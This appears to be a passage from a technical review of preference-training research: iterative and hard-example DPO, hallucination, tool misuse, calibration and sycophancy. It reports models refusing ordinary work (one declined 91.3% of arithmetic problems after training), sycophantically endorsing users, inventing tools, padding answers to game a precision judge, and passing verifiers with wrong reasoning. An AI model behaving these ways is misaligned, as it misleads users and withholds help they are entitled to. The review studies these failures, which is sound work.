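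| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 |

Ordinary DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO in every case, though it left the smallest Gemma model slightly worse than before training.

Both parts of the method help. On Qwen2-7B, swapping alone lowered ordinary DPO's rate from 23.8% to 17.6%, and the extra margin alone lowered it to 15.0%. The margin helps even when misordered pairs aren't swapped, because a pair with a false chosen answer and a true rejected one has d = −1, which adds 100 to g and shrinks the misleading pair's weight almost to zero.

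GPT-4o-mini produced both the factuality labels and the final scores, so some of the gain may reflect its own errors, though its scores correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample of answers. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, is a better check because its answers are known. On its single-answer questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

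F-DPO makes a single pass over fixed data instead of training in rounds. It also has only two labels, with no separate one for an honest "I don't know", so it addresses false preferences more directly than missing knowledge.

### Invented hallucinations as hard negatives

Plausible falsehoods seem ideal as hard negatives. In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) used them to train HaluCheck, a pair of small models that judge whether an answer is a hallucination. A fact-checking model estimated how well the source text supported each false answer. Training moved from poorly supported falsehoods to more convincing ones in a single DPO run, with no fresh sampling between stages.

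On MedHallu, a set of medical questions, the three-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 56.6% to 78.2%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations it found with the share of its hallucination flags that were correct, rose from 0.50 to 0.76. On three question sets not used in training, its average accuracy rose from 54.6% to 59.2%.

The results for the one-billion-parameter version are less convincing. Its F1 on MedHallu rose from 0.11 to 0.66, but its accuracy was only 52.7%. Those figures imply that it flagged about 95% of the hallucinations and most of the correct answers. Calling every answer a hallucination would give an F1 of 0.67 on an evenly balanced test.

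HaluCheck learns to detect false answers, not to avoid writing them. A detector could serve as the judge in a DPO loop, but Pandit and colleagues didn't test that.

Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, trained models to produce better answers. Their models fill gaps in programs, where a typical hallucination is a call to a function that doesn't exist. For each gap, the chosen answer was the developer's original code, and the rejected answer was a plausible but wrong alternative written by a stronger model. They trained on the same 100,000 pairs in three ways. SFT used only the chosen code, while DPO and ORPO used both answers. ORPO combines a supervised term with a penalty on the rejected answer.

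| Exact matches on Delulu, a code hallucination test (%) | Before | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 45.9 | 58.7 | 13.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.9 | 61.7 | 24.2 | 62.4 |

DPO made both models far worse, while SFT and ORPO improved them with the same data. Erfanian and colleagues attribute this to answers that ran past the end of the gap, but that explains only part of the decline. Cutting the larger model's answers to the right number of lines made them much more similar to the correct code, but raised exact matches only from 24.2% to 25.8%. A more likely cause of the rest is that DPO tends to lower the chosen answer's probability along with the rejected one's, whereas SFT and ORPO directly raise the probability of the correct code. The risk is high here because the two answers may differ by a single name.

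In the experiment on difficulty, three language models judged the invented code without being told that it was wrong, and its difficulty was the share of judgments that accepted it. SFT on 5,000 easy, medium or hard examples gave 32.7%, 37.4% and 37.7% exact matches. Harder examples did better than easy ones, but all three scores are below the untrained model's 42.9%. Another run on 5,000 random examples scored 18.7%, below even the easy group, which is hard to explain if only difficulty varied. SFT doesn't train on the invented code, so the result concerns which gaps to train on and doesn't show that DPO benefits from harder negatives.

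### Teaching a model to decline

An assistant that can call outside tools faces a version of the missing-knowledge problem. If someone asks for the current time and the model has no clock, it should say so. Yin, Sha and colleagues (*The Reasoning Trap*, 2025) tested whether models instead invent a tool and its output, or misuse an irrelevant one. They took a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO to reason about tools, and tried to reduce these errors with one stage of DPO.

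The preference pairs covered both possible failures, making something up when the right tool was missing and refusing to help when it was available. The chosen response was to acknowledge that the tool was missing in the first case and to use it in the second.

| | Hallucination with no tools (%) | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool (%) | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
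| After GRPO | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| GRPO, with a warning in the prompt | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| GRPO, then DPO | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

DPO reversed a little over 60% of the rise in hallucination, but also about half of the gain in tool use. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off fundamental, but one DPO run on one model can't establish that, especially since a different ratio of the two kinds of pair might have given a better balance.

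Their other finding may matter more for loops that focus on mathematics. Training with GRPO on GSM8K alone, with no tools in the training data, also increased tool hallucination as mathematical accuracy rose. They didn't repeat this with iterative DPO, but rising scores on hard mathematics problems still aren't evidence that a model has become more honest about its limits.

Training can also make a model decline far too often. Wei and colleagues used supervised training to teach Llama to say "I don't know" to the factual questions it had failed 256 times, and it began to decline arithmetic problems too. It declined 91.3% of GSM8K problems and answered only 2.4% correctly, although it had solved 83.0% before training. The version trained with GRPO and a neutral score for "I don't know" declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%. This may be partly because GRPO makes "I don't know" less likely when another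 sample is right and more likely when the others are wrong, whereas supervised training teaches the model to copy a label.

### One-shot DPO, four rounds and online RL

*TruthRL* also compares one-shot DPO, iterative DPO and GRPO directly. Wei and colleagues used each method to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on CRAG, with retrieved documents alongside each question, then tested the resulting models on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. They define truthfulness as the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the full breakdown can be calculated from the scores they report.

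| Average over four tests (%) | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 | 8.2 | 54.1 | −16.4 |
| One-shot DPO | 41.0 | 7.9 | 51.1 | −10.1 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 44.3 | 7.0 | 48.7 | −4.4 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 45.6 | 8.7 | 45.7 | −0.1 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 44.3 | 24.0 | 31.7 | 12.6 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 40.8 | 16.4 | 42.8 | −2.0 |
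| GRPO, rewarding accuracy only | 52.2 | 0.1 | 47.7 | 4.5 |
| GRPO, neutral score for "I don't know" | 44.4 | 36.8 | 18.8 | 25.6 |

Three rounds of DPO cut wrong answers by about 19 points compared with one-shot DPO. In the first two rounds, this was mostly because the model got more questions right. In the third, it got slightly fewer right but declined to answer almost three times as often, which accounts for the whole fall in wrong answers from the second round. Measured by accuracy alone, the third round would look like a small setback, although it was the most useful.

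The fourth round reversed much of this improvement on all four tests. A developer who had chosen four rounds in advance would have ended with 42.8% wrong answers, still better than one-shot DPO but much worse than the third round. Choosing the third round after seeing the test scores also makes the method look slightly better than it is. In practice, developers would need to choose the round using held-out questions, scoring false answers and refusals separately.

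GRPO with the neutral score answered the same share of questions correctly as the third round of DPO, to within 0.1 points. Its entire advantage came from declining more questions it would otherwise have got wrong. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it declined 84.5% of the time, while GRPO with the accuracy-only reward was wrong nearly every time. GRPO with that reward also gave more wrong answers than the third round of DPO, so the choice of reward mattered more for hallucination here than the choice between DPO and GRPO.

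The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of repetition. A first round with the same pairs and settings should match one-shot DPO, but its wrong-answer rate was 2.4 points lower, so either something else differed or the runs vary by about that much. That gap is too small to explain the improvement by the third round.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving a full point for "I don't know" on questions the model had failed before training. Average truthfulness fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest the labels went out of date as the model changed, which is also why hard-sample loops remeasure difficulty each round. Iterative DPO could refresh such labels between rounds, but they didn't test that.

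### Long answers

A long answer can contain both true and false claims. The obvious score is precision, the share of claims that are correct, but a model can raise it by saying less. Chen and colleagues compared one-shot DPO with GRPO on this problem, again using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They judged answers with VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results.

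For DPO, they sampled ten answers to each of about 4,000 prompts and paired those with the largest difference in precision. The two answers had to be of similar length, because otherwise the chosen answer would usually be shorter and the model would learn brevity. For GRPO, the reward was

F / (T + 1) + 0.1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's

F is the number of correct claims and T is the total. The +1 also discourages very short answers, because one correct claim out of one scores 0.5, while 50 out of 50 score 0.98.

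| Average over six tests | Precision (%) | Correct claims per answer | Win rate against the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| SFT, then one-shot DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO on precision alone | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO with both terms | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

One-shot DPO and the full version of GRPO reached almost the same precision, but GRPO had a higher win rate when GPT-4o judged which answers people would want. DPO's lower win rate may be due partly to its preference pairs, which took no account of relevance, and not only to stale data. Removing relevance from GRPO's reward lowered its win rate by 10.9 points, about two-thirds of its lead over DPO. Pairs that account for relevance might therefore close much of the gap without online training.

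Relevance matters because it is easy to produce true statements that don't answer the question. In an early run, a model was asked about Leon Wildes, an immigration lawyer. Its answer gave his profession, included a disclaimer that it had few details, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues did not test an iterative version of DPO, and no human checked the final answers. But their results show that one round of DPO can greatly improve factual precision when the judge measures it. This is consistent with the F-DPO results, where the same loss increased or reduced hallucination depending on what the preference pairs rewarded.

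### Consistency and calibration

A model that scores 60% on a test may solve the same 60% of the questions every time, or it may have a 60% chance on every question. The first model is more reliable, because a user can learn what it's good at. You can tell them apart by sampling several answers to each question and taking the most common one. The first model's score stays at 60%, while the second's rises to 73% with nine samples and two possible answers per question.

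Wei and colleagues ran this kind of vote on CRAG. Before training, taking the majority of more samples gave Llama more correct answers, more "I don't know" answers and fewer hallucinations. After SFT or accuracy-only RL, the model almost never declined to answer, and with many samples its hallucination rate could be higher than the untrained model's. So training that improved the single-sample score also removed some of the uncertainty that voting could detect. They didn't test iterative DPO this way, but it may well have a similar effect, since its samples also become more alike over rounds.

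Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. One RL method that Wei and colleagues describe, called RLCR, asks for a confidence c with each answer and gives the reward

r = correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer is right with probability p, the average penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is smallest when c = p. The model does best by reporting its true chance of being right.

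A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate, because it may answer every question and give its bad guesses low confidence. Whether that's good enough depends on whether anyone reads the confidence scores. In *TruthRL*, the neutral score made the model's answers more confident on average and reduced the share of hallucinations among its confident answers. This is encouraging, but a full test of calibration would compare confidence with accuracy at every confidence level.

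### Sycophancy over three rounds

A reliable adviser shouldn't change its verdict to please whoever is asking. Researchers call this fault sycophancy. In its factual form, a model agrees with a false claim. In its social form, it endorses what users have done more readily than other people would. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, published in October 2026, used repeated rounds of preference training against the social form. Each round of their method, PlurPO, has four steps:

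1. A frozen copy of the model lists people whom the user's situation affects. If a researcher wants to have AI write conference reviews, these might be the papers' authors, the conference official in charge and the researcher's partner.
2. The current model writes ten answers, some of them from the viewpoint of those people.
3. The frozen copy plays the user and each of the others, and each accepts or vetoes every answer.
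4. An answer that everyone accepts becomes the chosen one, and an answer that someone vetoes becomes the rejected one. The current model trains on these pairs with the loss that Pang and colleagues used for mathematics, which adds a supervised term to DPO.

The main measure is the endorsement rate, the share of explicit verdicts that side with the user. On general advice questions, the aim was to match the human rate of about half. The number of explicit verdicts also changed a great deal, as this breakdown for Qwen3-8B on 1,000 test questions shows. The counts of endorsements and criticisms are calculated from the reported rates.

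| Advice questions | Endorsements | Criticisms | Endorsement rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95 | 20 | 82.6 |
| Round 1 | 126 | 25 | 83.4 |
| Round 2 | 141 | 60 | 70.1 |
| Round 3 | 126 | 154 | 45.0 |

The endorsement rate nearly halved because criticism became almost eight times as common. The model became more willing to disagree, which is useful, but it also endorsed users slightly more often in absolute terms than before training. Most answers still took no explicit side.

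Repeated rounds mattered less where the right answer was clearer. When users announced that they meant to harm someone, the endorsement rate dropped from 52.3% to 9.2% in the first round, then to 4.1% in the second and 2.7% in the third. For general advice, the first round brought no improvement, and the third brought the rate slightly below the human rate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues warn that further rounds would probably make the model too critical. They chose the number of rounds and other settings using separate advice questions with human answers, so the method still needed some outside evidence to determine when to stop.

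Much of the drop in endorsement seems to have come from the supervised term. In the tuning runs, the final endorsement rate was 80.2% with plain DPO and 57.3% with the supervised term at the adopted strength. Stronger settings mostly lowered the rate further, but the model increasingly replied as if it were one of the people in the user's story. An extra stage of training, on pairs where the preferred reply was in an assistant's voice, largely fixed this.

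The best test of reliability used two accounts of the same quarrel, one from each side. A consistent model shouldn't clear both narrators of blame. Averaged over four models, the share of quarrels in which the model cleared both fell from 62.9% to 26.6% after training. On ordinary accounts of quarrels, Qwen3-8B also blamed more users whom readers had judged to be in the right, so part of the improvement came from a general shift towards criticism.

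None of this measures whether the advice is factually correct. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that social and factual sycophancy arise from different mechanisms inside models, so a training loop that reduces one may not change the other.

### Rounds, hard samples and factuality together

| Study or method | Repeated rounds | Hard-sample targeting | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
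| Iterative DPO in *TruthRL* | Yes | Not tested | Correct, declined and wrong answers |
| PlurPO | Yes | No | Social sycophancy |
| HaluCheck | No | Yes | Detection of hallucinations |
| Code completion with invented errors | No | Yes, tested only with SFT | Hallucinations in code |
| F-DPO | No | No | Hallucination rate |
| DPO for missing tools | No | No | Invented or misused tools |
| DPO for long answers | No | No | Precision, detail and relevance |
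| SAI-DPO | Yes | Yes | Accuracy in mathematics |

No study in the table combines all three. DOTA and LegalDrill come closest, since both repeat DPO in rounds and focus on pairs the model ranks badly. DOTA's tests include factual knowledge, and LegalDrill's include a check for errors in legal reasoning. But their main results are accuracy scores, which don't distinguish an invented answer from an honest refusal.

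It would be risky to add up the separate results, because the parts can work against each other. The third round in *TruthRL* helped by training the model to decline questions it would probably have got wrong. A hard-sample method that ranks questions by pass rate would select many of the same questions and, with an ordinary verifier, reward the occasional lucky guess.

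## When does training on hard examples make the model worse?

A loop that favours questions with low pass rates can end up rewarding lucky guesses. In several experiments, dropping the hardest pairs or giving them less weight also worked better than ordinary DPO. Researchers have suggested that these pairs may be too hard for the model to learn from, that the loss may give them too much weight, or that their labels may be wrong.

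### Dropping the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues, who measured a pair's difficulty by how late DPO learns it, then tested how hard pairs affect training. They used four chat models with seven to nine billion parameters and two public datasets, UltraFeedback and the smaller, cleaner Argilla set of about 7,000 pairs. They trained each model for one epoch in three ways: on all the pairs in random order, on all the pairs from easiest to hardest, and on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. A reward model compared the trained models' answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's.

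When models trained on pairs ordered from easy to hard, the win rate rose at first, then fell when training reached the hardest pairs. On UltraFeedback, including the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% across the four models. Shuffling the easy pairs gave about the same result as sorting them, so leaving out the hard pairs mattered more than the order.

The resulting method, Selective DPO, keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback and trains on it from easy to hard.

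| Win rate (%) | DPO | Selective DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 12.5 | 28.9 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1 | 27.1 | 12.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 17.0 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 15.5 | 25.3 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 18.2 | 24.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 15.9 | 24.1 | 8.2 |

The paper's headline gain of 9 to 16 points in win rate is not corrected for answer length. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers. Correcting for length reduces the gain to between 7 and 12 points, which is still large for a method that discards half the data.

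The table probably makes Selective DPO look slightly better than it is. The DPO scores come from the paper that introduced SimPO, whereas the Selective DPO researchers tuned their own method's learning rate. They also chose the 50% cut-off using the same 805 prompts as the final AlpacaEval test, though with a different judge. But DPO also did worse than training on easy pairs alone in their own runs, where they tuned its learning rate.

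### Limited capacity or bad labels?

Gao and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs, and Mistral-7B's performance still dropped. If most of those pairs had the wrong answer marked as chosen, the swap should have improved performance.

This experiment doesn't rule out mislabelling in a minority of the hard pairs. If 30% were mislabelled, swapping all of them would leave 70% mislabelled. In a more informative experiment on UltraFeedback, the researchers used a reward model to find the pairs that looked mislabelled and swapped only those. The length-controlled win rate rose by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama, compared with 12.0 and 6.7 for Selective DPO. Mislabelling that a reward model can detect therefore explains little of the harm. Neither experiment addresses pairs whose answers are about equally good, because swapping those replaces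 one arbitrary label with another.

Gao and colleagues also checked whether the model was forgetting easy pairs as the data changed. Mixing randomly chosen pairs into every batch didn't help, and neither did raising or lowering the learning rate.

The researchers think the hardest pairs make the model worse because they exceed its capacity. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla pairs from easy to hard, with ten runs per size, and fitted a parabola to the win rates. The curve peaked after 64% of the data for the three-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one, or roughly 4,500 and 5,700 pairs. The exact percentages depend on the choice of a parabola, but the larger model's later peak supports the capacity explanation, since a wrong label is wrong for a model of any size. The result doesn't prove that explanation, because a larger model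 might also suffer less from noisy labels.

An example's difficulty also seems to depend partly on the model. A seven-billion-parameter model benefited from a difficulty ranking made by three-billion-parameter models, but slightly more from its own.

Capacity here means the number of parameters, which doesn't change between rounds of DPO. A pair that is too hard in the first round may become learnable once the model has improved, but these experiments used fixed data and a single epoch, so they can't show whether this happens.

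### Why DPO rarely reverses a wrong ranking

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested whether a model trained with DPO gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked training pairs when the validation loss was lowest. The loss fell mostly because DPO widened the margin on pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

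The DPO loss explains why. Let c be the pair's preference perplexity, the measure DOTA uses, but calculated with the reference model. Then c is positive when the reference model favours the rejected answer.

To reverse the ranking, training has to raise the chosen answer's log-ratio above the rejected answer's by at least c. The implicit reward margin must therefore reach βc, which means that the loss on that pair must fall to

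−log σ( βc )

| Reference model's preference for the rejected answer, c | Margin needed at β = 0.1 | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 |

Every pair starts with the same loss, 0.69, and the same weight, so DPO's built-in weighting doesn't help at first. Long answers can easily produce values of c in the tens, and Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to learn were much longer than the easy ones. The easy pairs also had less ambiguous labels, which is consistent with near-ties causing some of the harm in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

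Some pairs should stay misranked. If a share a of people prefer the chosen answer, the ideal DPO solution widens the gap in log-probability by

(1/β) · log( a / (1 − a) )

With β = 0.1, this is about 4 when 60% of people prefer the chosen answer and 22 when 90% do. A pair with c = 5 and a 60% preference would remain misranked even after perfect training. Such pairs account for only a small part of the shortfall. Chen and colleagues estimated that Zephyr 7B, a chat model trained with DPO, would rank about 99% of pairs correctly after perfect training with a typical β, but the actual figure was 42%.

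Pushing harder to correct the rankings can also make the model worse. Early in Pythia's training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together, but once the model had moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The researchers suspect that widening the margins on fixed pairs eventually damages the general writing ability the model learned in pre-training.

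### Less weight on misranked pairs

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, took that finding as a reason to reduce DPO's emphasis on misranked pairs. Let p = σ(margin), the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the recorded preference. The DPO loss is −log p, and FocalPO changes it to

loss = −p^γ · log p

with γ = 0.05. The factor p^γ is close to 1 for a correctly ranked pair and shrinks towards zero for a badly misranked one. As a comparison, the researchers also tried multiplying the DPO loss by 1 − p, which shrinks the loss on correctly ranked pairs.

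| | DPO | FocalPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 48.2 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Arena-Hard (%) | 33.1 | 34.6 |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 20.6 | 22.5 |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard (%) | 16.4 | 17.1 |

FocalPO beat DPO on both models, while the version that emphasised misranked pairs did worse than DPO. Differentiating each loss gives the weight of a pair in the gradient and shows how far each method departs from DPO:

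| Implicit reward margin | DPO | FocalPO | Emphasis on misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.05 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| +1 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| +3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

FocalPO gives most misranked pairs more weight than correctly ranked ones, although Liu and colleagues describe it as focusing on pairs the model already ranks correctly. The weight peaks at a margin of about −2.3, and a misranked pair gets less weight than a pair at zero only if its margin is below about −7. With β = 0.01, the setting for Mistral, a margin of −3 would require the rejected answer's log-ratio to exceed the chosen one's by 300. Most pairs probably stay much closer to zero, where FocalPO is almost the same as DPO. A gain of 6.5 points from such a small change is surprising, and the main scores have no error estimates.

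The version that emphasises misranked pairs is a much bigger change. It halves the weight of a pair with a margin of +1 and almost ignores one with a margin of +3. The comparison is therefore evidence that heavily emphasising misranked pairs makes the model worse. A milder emphasis might not.

Chen and colleagues' finding is also less closely related to FocalPO than it appears, because the two papers define "misranked" differently. Chen and colleagues compare the model's probabilities for the two answers, while FocalPO uses the implicit reward margin, which starts at zero for every pair. Suppose the reference model's log-probability is 20 higher for the rejected answer than for the preferred one (c = 20), and training has halved that gap. At β = 0.1 the margin is +1, so FocalPO treats the pair as correctly ranked, although the model still gives the rejected answer a much higher probability.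 DPO's failure to reverse misrankings as Chen and colleagues define them therefore doesn't establish that training on pairs with negative margins is wasted effort.

### Near-ties

A preference label records which answer won but not by how much. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, show the effect in a setting where every solution has an exact score. They train neural networks to solve routing and packing problems by comparing pairs of solutions. The ordinary preference loss treats two solutions whose scores differ by 0.01 in the same way as two whose scores differ by 10. Their remedy multiplies the loss on a pair by

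1 + λ · (gap in score) / (average gap in the batch)

With λ = 1, a nearly tied pair gets a weight of about 1, while a pair with three times the average gap gets a weight of 4. One task is to collect the most valuable set of prizes within a travel budget. On problems with 100 locations, the size used in training, the weighted and unweighted versions both scored 33.3. On problems with 1,000 locations, without further training, the weighted version scored 99.6 and the unweighted one 41.2.

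These solvers aren't language models, and exact scores are rarely available for open-ended answers. But a simple calculation shows how near-ties could come to dominate DPO too. Suppose 80 of 100 pairs have a clear winner, and training brings their margins to 3. The other 20 are near-ties with more or less random labels, so there is no general pattern to learn and their margins stay around zero. The clear pairs now have a weight of about 0.05 each, or 3.8 in total, while the near-ties have 0.5 each, or 10 in total, which is nearly three-quarters of the weight.

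If this happens in practice, it would explain why removing hard pairs helps but swapping their labels doesn't. It would also be a reason to use soft targets, such as those in DP3O.

### Wrong solutions that pass the check

A verifier for mathematics avoids near-ties, but it can accept bad solutions. In their work on PACE, Rao and colleagues measured how often this happens. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each problem, and a program compared the final answers with the answer key. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. The easiest problems took two attempts, while for the hardest, the program rejected the first four and accepted at least one of the next four.

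Three mathematicians with PhDs then graded 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group each solution came from. Two language models graded 1,000 from each group.

| Accepted solutions judged wrong (%) | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28 | 35 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8 | 18.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7 | 9.5 | 12.6 |

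Since the final answers had matched the key, most of the faults must lie in the reasoning. The three graders disagree widely about how common these faults are, probably because some are stricter than others, but all of them found more on the harder problems. The rise from 28% to 49% is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Bayes' theorem predicts a rise like this. Let α be the probability that the model solves a problem properly, and ε the probability that the verifier accepts a bad solution. If the verifier accepts every good solution, the share of accepted solutions that are bad is

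(1 − α) · ε / ( α + (1 − α) · ε )

| Chance of a proper solution, α | Bad solutions among those accepted, ε = 5% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 1% | 83% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row. Bad solutions make up a larger share on hard problems because the model produces fewer good ones. For multiple-choice questions with four options (ε = 25%), the share at α = 5% would be 83%.

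The mathematicians' figures start much higher than the formula's and rise less steeply, so ε probably isn't the same for every problem. The formula shows that taking more samples doesn't make the accepted solutions to a given problem worse. Extra samples do harm by adding harder problems, which would have had no accepted solution with only a few samples.

Wrongly accepted solutions are a problem for methods that rank problems by pass rate. Suppose the model can't solve a problem at all, and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong solutions (ε = 5%). If its mistakes are independent, there is a 34% chance that it accepts at least one of eight solutions. A method such as SAI-DPO would then place the problem among the hardest in the solvable band. Requiring at least two accepted solutions would cut that chance to 6%. But a problem that the model solves one time in eight would then qualify only 26% of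 the time, instead of 66%, so the stricter filter would also remove many of the hard problems that the loop is meant to find.

### Drift, and a test with false answer keys

Hard problems also require a bigger change to the model, even with a perfect verifier. If the model solves a problem once in N attempts, Rao and colleagues' lower bound on the KL divergence needed to reach a success rate of η is roughly

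η · log N − H(η)

where H(η) = −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η), which doesn't depend on N. With a target of 90%, each doubling of N adds about 0.62. The growth is slow, but the bound is still about four times as high for a problem that the model solves one time in eight as for one it solves half the time.

Rao and colleagues also tested the effect of false labels directly by replacing the answer key with "0" for 20% of the problems and training Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds.

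| | Corrupted problems with a matching answer (%) | Accuracy, round 1 (%) | Accuracy, round 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 samples | 4.3 | 20.0 | 12.7 |
| 16 samples | 28.1 | 19.5 | 19.1 |
| PACE | 4.9 | 18.3 | 20.4 |

With 16 samples, the loop found far more answers that matched the false keys, as the theory predicts. But the loop with two samples found the fewest and ended up much worse, so the number of false labels isn't all that matters. The paper attributes the worse result to a shortage of useful pairs. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the false keys reduced the number of pairs by only 12%, and two samples worked well in the main experiment with correct keys.

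### Repairing demonstrations instead

People judge hard tasks less reliably, so iterative DPO that concentrates on them may get worse preference labels. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested iterative DPO with unreliable labels. A small model wrote the demonstrations for a larger model's supervised fine-tuning, and a classifier built from the same small model then judged pairs of the larger model's answers. In one case, a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 70-billion-parameter model on database queries.

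Fine-tuning on the flawed demonstrations still made the larger model better than its supervisor. Several rounds of DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes lowered the score. DPO helped when a judge with access to the correct answers made the comparisons, so the preference labels were a large part of the problem.

Changing β did not easily solve the problem. A small β worked best when the comparisons were accurate, because it let the model change a lot, but it made the model worse when they were unreliable. In that case, only a narrow range of larger values improved the model. But a large β also makes it harder for the model to move away from mistakes it learned from the demonstrations.

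The researchers' alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it has not seen, so that it can't repeat memorised mistakes.
3. Ask the unreliable judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace demonstrations that lose, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with those on which the judge is most confident.
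5. Fine-tune a new model from the original pre-trained one on the repaired data, and repeat.

The judge only has to be right more often than not to improve the set of demonstrations. Suppose there are 100 prompts where exactly one of the old and new answers is correct, and half of the old answers are correct. A judge who picks the correct answer 60% of the time raises the number of correct demonstrations from 50 to 60. A mistaken comparison leaves one poor demonstration in the dataset, whereas in DPO it pushes the model towards a worse answer, and the next round starts from that model.

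This method beat DPO in all four tests, which covered mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. Replacing demonstrations without the comparisons made the model worse. The advantage also held with human labellers who had only one to two minutes to write each answer and at most a minute to compare two. For example, one labeller explained "random forest" as a kind of woodland, and another replaced this with the model's description of the machine-learning method.

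Ye and colleagues' study suggests that when a task is too hard to judge well, using the feedback to choose better demonstrations can be safer than optimising the model directly against it. This evidence is indirect, because they didn't select hard examples.

### Do these results contradict the favourable ones?

Most of the apparent conflict comes from different meanings of "hard".

| Method | What counts as hard | Source of the labels | New answers each round | Effect of favouring hard examples |
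|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective DPO | Pairs that DPO learns late | AI judge | No | Worse |
| FocalPO | Pairs with negative margins | AI judge or reward model | No | Worse, with heavy emphasis |
| SAI-DPO | Problems with a low pass rate | Answer key | Yes | Better, when combined with weak topics |
| Lu and colleagues | Wrong solutions that are nearly right | Mathematical verifier | No | Better |
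| DOTA | Pairs that the model strongly misranks | Reward model | Yes | Better |
| Qi and colleagues | Pairs with the smallest margins | Existing preference labels | No | Better in most comparisons |

The findings of Selective DPO and SAI-DPO are compatible, because a hard prompt doesn't always produce a hard preference pair. The hardest pairs in UltraFeedback may contain two decent answers to an easy request, with a label that reflects one judge's taste.

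Like Selective DPO, SAI-DPO discards the hardest examples, dropping any problem that the model fails on all eight attempts. The two methods treat easy examples differently, but neither result supports going to an extreme. Selective DPO did worse when it kept only the easiest pairs, and in SAI-DPO's experiments, training on a fixed set of the hardest problems was worse than random sampling.

PACE provides further evidence for using hard negatives when a verifier supplies the labels. When Rao and colleagues replaced the wrong solutions in PACE's preference pairs with random ones, average accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 22.2% to 19.8%.

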